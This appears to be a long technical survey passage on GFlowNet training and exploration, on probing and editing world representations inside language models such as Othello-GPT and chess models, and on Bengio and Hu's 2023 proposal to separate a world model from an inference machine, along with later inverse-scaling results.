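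The GFlowNet came close to the correct distribution at all three settings. MCMC needed exponentially more samples to reach a given accuracy, and took much longer to visit every peak when R₀ was small. Of the two standard reinforcement learning methods tested, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) found all the peaks, but more slowly than the GFlowNet and only with an unusually strong bonus for random behaviour. Soft actor-critic, which has such a bonus built in, found at most 10 of the 16 peaks.

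The molecule task was far larger. The program joined up to eight fragments from a library of 72, which allows up to 10¹⁶ states. The reward was a second network's estimate of how strongly a molecule would bind to the protein soluble epoxide hydrolase. That network had learned from 300,000 molecules scored by docking software, and most of its scores fell between 0 and 10. The baselines included MARS, an MCMC method designed for molecules. After each method had generated a million molecules, the average scores of the best ones were as follows.

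| Method | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Average similarity within top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.34 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 8.03 | 7.64 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 8.08 | 7.82 | 0.62 |

The differences in score are small at the top of the list and grow further down, but the difference in variety is larger. Similarity here is a standard measure of shared chemical structure, and a random program would score 0.23. Among molecules scoring above 8, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct core structures, against fewer than 100 for MARS. A fourth method, which combined a variational autoencoder with Bayesian optimisation, averaged 6.03 for its top ten but produced only about 1,000 molecules in the same computing time.

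In another test, each method proposed batches of 200 molecules, ran the docking software on them and retrained its reward network on the results. After 1,800 dockings, the GFlowNet's ten best molecules had an average score of 8.83, compared with 8.27 for MARS. All of these scores are computer-generated, and Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues note that real drug design would also have to consider toxicity and whether anyone can make the molecule.

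For inference, it matters more whether the network sampled in the right proportions, and on molecules it did so only roughly. It was trained to sample each molecule in proportion to the tenth power of its score, so a molecule scoring 8 should be 3.8 times as likely as one scoring 7. On a log-log plot of the network's estimated flows against this target, the slope was 0.58 instead of 1, which implies a ratio of about 2.2. The network gave too little flow to the best molecules, probably because it rarely saw them. A chemist looking for varied leads can accept this error, but it would mislead someone who reads the frequencies as posterior probabilities.

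### Gains from trajectory balance

Flow matching and detailed balance both compare neighbouring steps, so when the program finds a valuable object, the first correction reaches only the last step of the path. Further visits pass the correction back to earlier steps. With the trajectory-balance loss, an unexpected reward changes the probability of every action on the path at once.

Whitammer and colleagues tested the effect of path length with strings of 120 bits. They hid 60 target strings and gave higher rewards to strings closer to one of them. Depending on the setting, the program added between one and ten bits per action, so a string took between 12 and 120 actions. Flow matching did better with shorter paths, as expected if credit for the reward passes back slowly along a path. Trajectory balance gave the best match between probability and reward at every setting, and found more of the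 targets in a given amount of training.

On the molecule task, trajectory balance matched held-out rewards more closely than flow matching or detailed balance. It also ran up to five times as fast as flow matching, which has to evaluate the network on every possible previous state. In a third task, the researchers generated short proteins, scored by a classifier trained to recognise antimicrobial ones. The hundred best proteins from trajectory balance averaged a score of 0.85 and a difference of 18.4 edits from one another. Flow matching averaged 0.78 and 12.6, and soft actor-critic 0.80 and 8.4. On the small grids, where paths are shorter, trajectory balance was only slightly better than detailed balance.

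The corrections from the new loss depend on everything that happened along a randomly drawn path, so they vary a lot from one path to the next. Later researchers have used *subtrajectory balance*, which applies the same equation to segments of a path. This makes the corrections less noisy, but credit travels back along the path somewhat more slowly.

### How new is the method?

Researchers were already trying to sample in proportion to reward before 2021. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues cite a 2019 method that did so for objects that can be built in only one order, and they claim the extension to objects that can be built in several orders as their own contribution. Later work found more closely related methods in two fields.

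One is variational inference, the family of methods behind the variational autoencoder. In *GFlowNets and variational inference*, Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) proved that

∇ KL(P_F ‖ P_B) = ½ E[∇L(τ)]

when the trajectories come from the forward policy itself and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to that policy's parameters. P_B here means the ideal distribution over trajectories, which picks an object in proportion to its reward and then works backwards to the start. On the two-bit strings with a fair-coin policy, both sides give −0.224 for the log-odds of the first bit. Averaged over many samples, then, trajectory balance pushes the policy in the same direction as a standard variational objective. The learned Z has a counterpart as well: it acts like the running average that users of variational methods subtract to make their gradient estimates less noisy.

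The equivalence no longer holds when the trajectories come from another source, such as a more exploratory policy or a store of old data. Variational methods must then weight each sample by how much more or less likely it is under the distribution of interest, and a few samples with very large weights can outweigh all the others. A correct GFlowNet has zero loss on every trajectory, whatever its source, so training needs no weights. Whitammer and colleagues argue that this helps most when the target has many modes. They also trained GFlowNets directly on variational objectives and found no improvement over the flow-based losses. However, *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) later described conditions under which such objectives train them efficiently.

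The other related method is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random as well as for succeeding. With suitable settings, it produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the reward at its end. This matches a GFlowNet if each object can be built in only one order. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when there are several orders, the method favours objects that many paths lead to. It would therefore give "both causes" the wrong figure of 10%. A simple fix is to multiply each trajectory's reward by its backward probability, so that the shares for all of an object's build orders add up to its original reward.

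*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) recast GFlowNet training as entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) then matched the trajectory balance loss with path consistency learning and the detailed balance loss with soft Q-learning. Both reinforcement learning methods date from 2017. In the paper's experiments, the program could assign values to six variables in any order, with five possible values for each. With the corrected reward, the two losses in each pair performed about equally well, and trajectory balance and path consistency learning did best overall.

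These results considerably narrow the claim to novelty. The 120-bit strings and the proteins can each be built in only one order, so the gains on them cannot come from handling several orders. They come from scoring whole paths, which path consistency learning already did, and that method was not among the baselines. GFlowNets differ from variational inference by training on trajectories from any source, and from uncorrected reinforcement learning by using a backward policy. A corrected reinforcement learning method has both features. The remaining difference is mostly in formulation, although the GFlowNet version makes it easier to see that the task is inference and that the backward policy can vary.

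### Missed modes and the need to explore

The guarantees assume that training covers every trajectory, but the loss can be low even when it doesn't. For example, a policy for the two-bit strings might always begin with 0, then add a 0 with probability 1/3 and a 1 with probability 2/3, while the learned Z has settled at 3. The loss on 00 is (ln(3 × 1/3 / 1))² = 0, and the loss on 01 is also zero. The policy therefore has zero loss on every string it generates, even though it never generates the strings beginning with 1, which should make up 70% of its output.

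Real networks give every action some probability, but that may not help much. If the same policy began with 1 once in a thousand strings and then tossed a fair coin, the loss on 11 would be about 62. The program would sample that string once in 2,000 draws, so the string would add only 0.03 to the average loss. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) describes a general problem in which the balance conditions can be badly violated on undiscovered modes while the measured loss seems to have converged. For an inference machine, the result would be a confident posterior that leaves out the right explanation, and the training record would not show the omission.

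Training can make the imbalance worse. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a loop in which the program finds the easily reached modes first, draws most of its new examples from them, and so keeps improving where it is already good. The usual remedy is to take a random action some of the time, 5% in the original molecule experiments. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) points out that this can fail once the policy has nearly collapsed onto a few modes, because random actions rarely reach the others. If reaching a missing mode takes ten consecutive yes/no choices that the policy almost never makes, a program that acts at random 5% of the time will reach it about once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

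The original grid experiments showed how much the choice of training data matters. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues trained two GFlowNets on fixed collections of trajectories across a 30 × 30 grid. One came from a random walk from the corner, and the other from picking end points evenly and tracing paths back to the start. The network trained on the evenly spread end points matched the target much better. Tracing paths backwards requires knowing in advance what the finished objects look like, which is easy on a grid but much harder when the aim is to discover unknown hypotheses.

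In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) found that exploration also depends on how one computes the gradient. The standard update treats the sampling of training trajectories as fixed. A full gradient would account for the policy's role in generating them, and could lower the average loss by steering the policy away from regions where the network's error is largest. Dall'Antonia and colleagues reversed this effect to steer the policy toward those regions, and reported faster convergence on standard benchmarks without a second network to guide exploration.

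Slow credit assignment also remains a problem. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) considers cases where high-reward objects share a part, such as a fragment common to all the good molecules. Trajectory balance is satisfied whether or not the flow runs through states that contain the shared part, so training may give that part too little credit. The paper proposes guided trajectory balance, which shifts the flow towards those states. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that when language models are trained with a reward that arrives only after a long text, many outputs end up with nearly identical openings.

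Better exploration usually takes more computing time. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) calls GFlowNets "notoriously difficult to train" and notes that many exploration strategies run the network repeatedly for each sample. Another option is to train several GFlowNets, hoping they will miss different modes, but *Mixture of GFlowNets* warns that networks trained separately on the same reward can settle on the same modes.

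## World states found inside language models, 2021 to 2026

A GFlowNet works from a world model that someone supplies as a reward, but any world model inside a language model must be implicit. Since 2021, researchers have looked for implicit world models by probing and then editing networks' activations. Both methods work very well in small networks trained on board games. The evidence from networks trained on ordinary text is weaker.

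### Probes and their controls

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a network that has only seen lists of moves in the board game Othello represents the board. They run thousands of games through the network, leaving its connections unchanged, and record the activations after every move. A simple program replays the same games and records what is on each square. The researchers then train the probe on most of this data to predict from the activations whether each square is black, white or empty, and count its errors on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, which lets it respond to combinations of activations.

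A low error rate does not prove that the network worked out the board. The activations may only preserve the list of moves, and a large enough probe with enough examples could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised this objection about probes for grammar and proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to output it, which the probe can do only by memorising the labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

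The network was ELMo, an early language model, and the real task was to name each word's part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the control, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left the real score almost unchanged. High accuracy from a large probe is therefore weak evidence on its own.

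Control tasks also have a weakness. They assume that activations contain nothing that helps predict the random labels, but each label depends only on the word, and activations usually identify the word. This problem affected the probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested it was selective.

As a different control, most of the studies below run the same probe on an untrained network with random connections. The right control also depends on what else a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different points in a chain of reasoning, where a probe might do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes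 trained on the unshuffled labels outperformed this control.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only readability. To test use, researchers edit the activations:

1. Give the network a partial game and read its board with the probe.
2. Choose one square and change the activations until the probe outputs a different state for it.
3. Let the network finish its computation from the changed activations.
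4. Compare its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and with what it predicted before the edit.

### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, applied both methods to BART and T5, two networks pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. They fine-tuned the networks on two kinds of text. Alchemy consists of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. TextWorld generates text adventures with rooms, doors and containers. In both, events have consequences that the text leaves out. For example, a chest that holds only a key becomes empty when the player picks up the key.

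A linear probe then classified statements such as "the chest is empty" using the activations at the words for the object. The table gives the percentage of whole situations for which the probe classified every statement correctly, and the same percentage for single objects or pairs of objects.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy: whole situation | Alchemy: single beaker | TextWorld: whole situation | TextWorld: object or pair |
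|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| T5, pretrained only | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Network fine-tuned without pretraining | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 81.2 |
| Untrained network | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most common final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The result for Alchemy is modest. The probe was correct for three beakers in four, but guessing that nothing had changed was correct for nearly two in three. The TextWorld result is clearer. For both datasets, pretraining on ordinary text contributed more than fine-tuning on the stories, which suggests that the networks had already learned some ability to track objects before fine-tuning.

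For the activation edit, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. One text ended with the first beaker being emptied, the other with the second. They took the activations for the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. The combined activations should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text described. After the swap, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

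Li, Nye and Andreas found that they could partly read the state of a world from inside networks that had learned mainly from ordinary text, and that the networks partly used this encoded state when writing. They left open whether the networks' mistakes in writing came from mistakes in the encoded state. They also stressed that their worlds were simple, with a handful of objects each.

### Othello-GPT

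Board games allow a cleaner test because the exact state is known after every move. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed them for this reason, and used prompts in chess notation to test what chess-trained networks had learned about the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked inside the network instead in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

They chose Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its training data contained only sequences of these tokens, with no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between human players.

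In new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

In early tests, linear probes misread at least 20.4% of squares, hardly better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7%, but never got below 25.4% on an untrained network. If the nonlinear probes had been computing the board from the moves, they should have done better on the untrained network, because its activations also carry information about the moves.

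The edits gave stronger evidence. In 1,000 test cases, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the encoded colour of one square and counted the moves the network wrongly predicted or omitted. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 if it had kept its old predictions. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the right answers for those boards, because they could not have appeared in its training games.

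An edit at a single layer was not enough, because the next layers could recompute the square from the list of moves. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc to its original colour. To make the change last, the researchers had to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

#### Mine and yours

The poor results from linear probes depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to output "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means a piece belonging to the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes trained on "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for black has to combine the relative colour with whose turn it is. A linear probe computes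 a weighted sum, which cannot reverse its answer from turn to turn.

Finding the right labels also made editing easier. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, while Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's direction, for example to push a square towards "mine". This left 0.10 errors per position when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 in both cases without an edit. A linear probe has little capacity to work out the rules of Othello, so the result also makes it much less likely that the probes were computing the board state themselves.

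However, Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the network often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It seems to use shortcuts as the board fills up, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the encoded board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably uses both the shortcuts and the encoded board.

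### One board model or many local rules?

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an encoded board, but not how it computes one. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from the summer of 2024, tried to reverse-engineer the computation and tentatively proposed that the network uses many separate rules for particular squares rather than a general procedure for flipping discs.

For example, when a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct it. The network seems to predict moves in a similar way. The report found neurons in three of the layers that almost perfectly recognised 75.2% of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle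 layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. The report could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

A later paper, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes how discs flip through rules that each specify a square, a direction and a number of discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses decision trees to find the neurons behind such rules.

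One reply is that a large set of partly reliable rules may be close to the best design available to the network. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, but a transformer, the type of network behind Othello-GPT and nearly all language models, cannot feed its finished answer for one move back into the early layers for the next. A comment on the *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* report points out that, when the network processes a later move, the finished board from an earlier move becomes available only after the layer that needed it has run. Nanda and colleagues also note that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves, and the network has only eight.

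Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defended the world-model reading with a different method. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and tested whether a linear map could turn one model's activations into another's. Similarity between the mapped activations ranged from about 69% to 97%, which Yuan and Søgaard present as considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier work provided.

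The similarity between models looks like weaker evidence to me than the edits, if anything. The comparison is between models, not with the board itself, and two networks that learned the same local rules would also have similar activations. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, those trained on random games still chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time, so high similarity cannot show that they represented the board correctly.

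Another result in the paper seems more relevant to the dispute. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for a single move, but the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

Both sides can be right about Othello-GPT, because it meets the standards of readability and use whether it computes the board with one rule or a thousand. The local rules matter more for coherence and transfer. A rule tied to squares A4, B4 and C4 doesn't help on a larger board, and rules that usually correct one another may fail together in a rare position. Researchers later tested coherence directly in domains such as taxi routes and planetary orbits.

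### Chess, programs and hidden processes

Othello-GPT's best results came from random games, so a clean board model may need artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million chess games played by people online. The networks read the game records one character at a time. The larger, 50-million-parameter network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game by the tenth turn.

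Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. To make the edits, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The network should then play as though the piece were gone. Its moves were legal on the altered board 92.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the edit. But the method was imprecise, and removing one pawn also blurred the encoding of others.

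Human games also have a latent variable that random games lack, the skill of the players, which isn't recorded in the moves but helps to predict them. A linear probe could tell weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then added a "high skill" direction to the activations while the network played against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. This raised the network's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, and from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that random moves look like those of weak players, so the network continues the game with weak moves. Adding the direction would then raise its estimate of the players' skill and so improve its moves.

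In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network on programs that steer a robot around a small grid. Each training example gives five pairs of before-and-after grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The study looked for the robot's states partway through the program, which never appear in the training text. After training on 500,000 examples, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems.

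As the network wrote programs, probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Average accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the largest nonlinear one. In the second half of training, this accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together. But the gap between the probes again raises the objection that a larger probe might itself be running the program.

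To test whether their probes were working from a record of the commands, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on the same activations with the meanings of the commands changed, as if "move" meant "turn right". A probe that worked from such a record should learn the changed meanings about as easily as the real ones. The new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the network itself had encoded something about what the commands do. Because this control changes the labels and leaves the activations alone, it tests what a probe can read from the activations. There is also slight evidence that the network encodes states that its program has yet to reach. The best probe predicted the state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% from assuming that the robot's current state would not change.

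In all these cases, the history determines the state exactly, but more often an observer can only assign probabilities to the possible states. In the earlier wet-road example, if each day's weather has a 90% chance of matching the day before and the road is wet on the first day, the probability that it rained that day is 0.69. The probability of rain on the second day is then 0.94 if the road is wet and 0.17 if it is dry. These posteriors are belief states, and they contain everything in the history that helps predict the next observation.

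*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol encodes beliefs about the hidden state of the process generating the symbols. The training data came from Mess3, an artificial process with three hidden states. A belief assigns a probability to each state, and the three probabilities add up to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can arise from different sequences of symbols form a fractal. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced this fractal closely.

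This may be the most interesting of the small experiments for the question of inference machines, because the network encoded the posterior that Bayes' rule would give, though nobody had trained it to output one. The result is mainly about readability, but it also bears on coherence, because different histories that lead to the same belief should land at the same point in the triangle. It leaves open whether the network treats those histories alike in every other way.

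### Networks trained on ordinary text

The game networks were trained on complete and correct records. Such a record determines the board, and the legal moves depend on little else, so tracking the board helps a network predict moves. Ordinary text omits most of the state of the world and contains errors and lies, and the next word is often easy to guess without knowing that state. The Othello results show that next-token training can produce a world model, but not that it usually does.

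In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama-2 models, which learned from ordinary text, encode the locations of places in the world, the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Linear probes could recover both locations and dates, and the encoding held up when the researchers reworded the prompts. Some individual neurons also tracked position or time reliably. Gurnee and Tegmark describe these as basic ingredients of a world model, which seems about right, though encoding a fixed fact such as the location of Rome is a much smaller achievement than tracking a board as it changes.

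Geography also needs a stricter control than board games. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) retrained its probes ten times on randomly shuffled target values and measured what share of the resulting error the real probe removed. If the real probe is off by 500 km on average and the shuffled ones by 2,000 km, the score is 1 − 500/2,000, or 0.75. This control rules out a probe that only memorises, but the probe may still be picking up only the rough geography already present in word counts. A probe also cannot show how much a network relies on its map. In the study by Matsutani and colleagues, that reliance depended on whether the prompt contained worked examples.

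#### How context shifts the encoding of truth

Researchers have also probed language models for whether a statement is true. Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones. But in earlier work cited in *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026), probes failed on negated statements, apparently because truth takes up two dimensions of the activations instead of one. Adarsh and colleagues studied how relevant text in the prompt, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, affects the encoding.

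They tested four models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SmolLM families. For each statement, they prompted the model once to support it and once to refute it, both with and without the extra context. They called the difference between the activations for the true and false answers a truth vector, and measured the angle θ between the truth vectors with and without context. An angle of 0° would mean that context left the direction unchanged, and 90° would mean that the two directions were unrelated.

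In the early layers, the angle θ was close to 90°. It fell sharply in the middle layers, to a minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, but never reached zero. After that, it levelled off or rose again. Context that contradicted what a model had learned in training produced larger angles than context that agreed with it. Context also tended to lengthen the vectors, so the activations for true and false answers moved further apart, although the results for the final layer were mixed in models other than Llama.

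However, θ would be the same if every statement in the dataset had the wrong label. For a true statement, the truth vector is the activation for supporting it minus the activation for refuting it. For a false statement, the subtraction is reversed, both with and without context. A wrong label therefore reverses both vectors, which does not change the angle between them or the ratio of their lengths. θ measures how context changes the encoding of support and refutation, which may or may not be the encoding of truth.

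Adarsh and colleagues have other evidence that does depend on the labels. Probes trained to classify statements as true or false were often most accurate in the middle layers, where the angles were smallest. Pushing the activations along the truth vectors also reliably flipped the models' answers. These edits meet the standard of use for whatever the vectors encode, but a flip from "support" to "refute" does not show whether that is truth or agreement.

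## Bengio's 2023 proposal to separate knowledge from inference

Researchers have to search a language model's activations for its knowledge because the network stores that knowledge in the same connections that produce its answers. In a March 2023 blog post, Bengio and Hu argued that this makes language models reason unreliably, and they proposed separating knowledge from inference. Bengio explained the idea further in his interview with Smith that spring. The argument included several claims about what language models could not do, and those claims have since been tested against newer models.

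### Two parts with opposite needs

By reasoning, Bengio and Hu mean asking and answering questions with a source of knowledge. The inference part of this is finding the modes, or most probable values, of

P(solution | query, knowledge)

A solution can include an explanation that links the question to the answer. In the wet-road example, the query is whether it rained, the knowledge is the three probabilities and the direction of causation, and the mode is "rain". Reporting only the mode would leave out the 31% chance that it didn't rain. Elsewhere in the post, Bengio and Hu go beyond this definition and ask for an inference machine that represents all the plausible answers and their probabilities.

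The game of Go illustrates why knowledge and inference need different amounts of machinery. The rules fit on a page, but the board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and finding the best move exactly is intractable. A champion-level program therefore needs a very large network. Bengio described DeepMind's AlphaGo to Smith as a system that only does inference, and that learns by playing against itself under the rules. (AlphaGo also searched many moves ahead during each game, so its network shortened the search without replacing it.)

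A world model has to learn from limited real data, which a large network can easily overfit. Bengio and Hu therefore want the world model to be compact. The inference machine approximates a computation that is too long to do exactly, and a larger network approximates it better. A language model uses one network for both jobs. Bengio and Hu suspect that the size it needs for inference leaves it with an overcomplicated world model, which would explain why it sometimes generalises badly.

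They also want the world model to be modular, so that a learner can change one piece and keep the rest. If a new law moves traffic to the other side of the road, drivers adjust one rule and reuse everything else they know. The model should also be causal. Bengio told Smith that he had never driven off a cliff, but could imagine the result because he knew what would cause what. The model should represent uncertainty too, because several theories usually fit the same data, and acting is safer when they agree. The world model could be a neural network that scores how well a solution fits a question, rather than a list of readable rules.

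Later in the interview, Bengio retracted the idea of using a single network as the world model, saying that there are too many possible theories. He proposed instead that a generative network produce pieces of theory relevant to the situation, such as what tends to happen when dogs chase cats, and produce each piece in proportion to its probability. The system can then compare each piece with observations and use it to score answers.

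This revision weakens the contrast with language models, because they can also write down a rule before applying it. The main remaining difference is that Bengio's system would test the rule against data.

### Training by checking

The proposed training loop is simple:

1. Choose a question.
2. Have the inference machine build a solution step by step.
3. Use the world model to score how well the solution agrees with the relevant knowledge.
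4. Adjust the inference machine, using the score as a reward, and repeat with another question.

Bengio gave Smith the example of proving a theorem. The world model checks that each step follows from known facts, such as x + y = y + x. The inference machine chooses which facts to combine and in what order, which is harder because there are exponentially many possibilities. During training, it gets a low reward if it makes up a step. Bengio and Hu proposed using GFlowNets for this training.

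The world model can learn at the same time. Given an unlabeled image, the inference machine proposes a story that explains it, and the world model scores the story. The world model then trains on the image and story together, much as in the wake phase of wake-sleep training.

Only computing time limits the number of practice questions, so Bengio and Hu conclude that the inference machine can be very large with little risk of overfitting (learning the peculiarities of a limited set of examples).

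The argument seems right, but the inference machine will still copy the world model's errors. If the rain table gave P(wet | rain) as 0.5 instead of 0.9, more practice would only make the network give 0.56 more consistently, instead of the correct 0.69. The practice questions also have to cover what users will ask, or the network may fail on cases like the hosed road.

Bengio and Hu describe two routes to such a system. In the short term, researchers could encourage the world model inside a language model to become more modular, causal and uncertain. They could also train the language model to generate an "inner voice", a hidden sequence of words that helps explain the text around it. In the long term, Bengio and Hu argue, researchers should build the world model and inference machine separately and train them together.

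### Inverse scaling after 2023

Bengio and Hu thought that further scaling was unlikely to make language models reliable. They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry met the criteria for a second or grand prize.

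One winning task redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value. Another asks the model to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", which larger models more often fail to reproduce. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. This fits the case for separation well, because the prompt changes one fact, as the rainy season changed one entry in the rain table, but the network keeps using the old fact.

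However, the trend was already in doubt when the post appeared. Four months earlier, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* that performance can fall with model size and then recover. The May 2023 version of their paper covers all 11 tasks and adds PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as the largest models in the contest. Performance still declined with size on four tasks, but it recovered in the largest model on six and rose throughout on one. One worked example in the prompt flattened or reversed the decline on those four. But the best models still scored near chance on questions with an added "not".

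Newer models do very well on several of these tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. These are reasoning models, which can write a long chain of thought before answering. All three scored above 98% on modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". Accuracy on most of the nine tasks stayed flat or rose as the models reasoned for longer. The experiment varied the length of reasoning, not model size, so it doesn't directly test the original trend.

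Gema and colleagues also designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model must count the games in a prompt that mentions a board game and a video game, along with irrelevant details such as a 13% chance that they came from abroad. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2 without extended reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. Its accuracy on such questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning lengthened. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractors.

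In 2026, larger or newer models still sometimes do worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares models that process images and text, and lists 13 kinds of task with inverse scaling in at least three of four model families. One of these, reasoning about several views of a scene, had inverse scaling in all four. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, GPT-4o Mini scored 73% on negations and exceptions, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 47% with extended thinking. Getting 11 and 7 answers right out of 15 would give these percentages, so each may rest on very few answers. Newer models did better in most categories. On naive physics errors, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% and GPT-4o scored 40%.

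Bengio and Hu were right that making models bigger does not improve them at every task, but the prize tasks predicted poorly what later models would fail at. Since 2023, developers have also added much more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so it is now hard to tell whether scaling alone would have made models reliable.

### Arithmetic and harder mathematics

Bengio told Smith that ChatGPT did well on one-digit sums and products but usually failed with three-digit numbers, even when asked to work step by step. Most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Frontier models still cannot do five-digit multiplication without written steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy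 collapsed at four, and all of them failed at fifteen.

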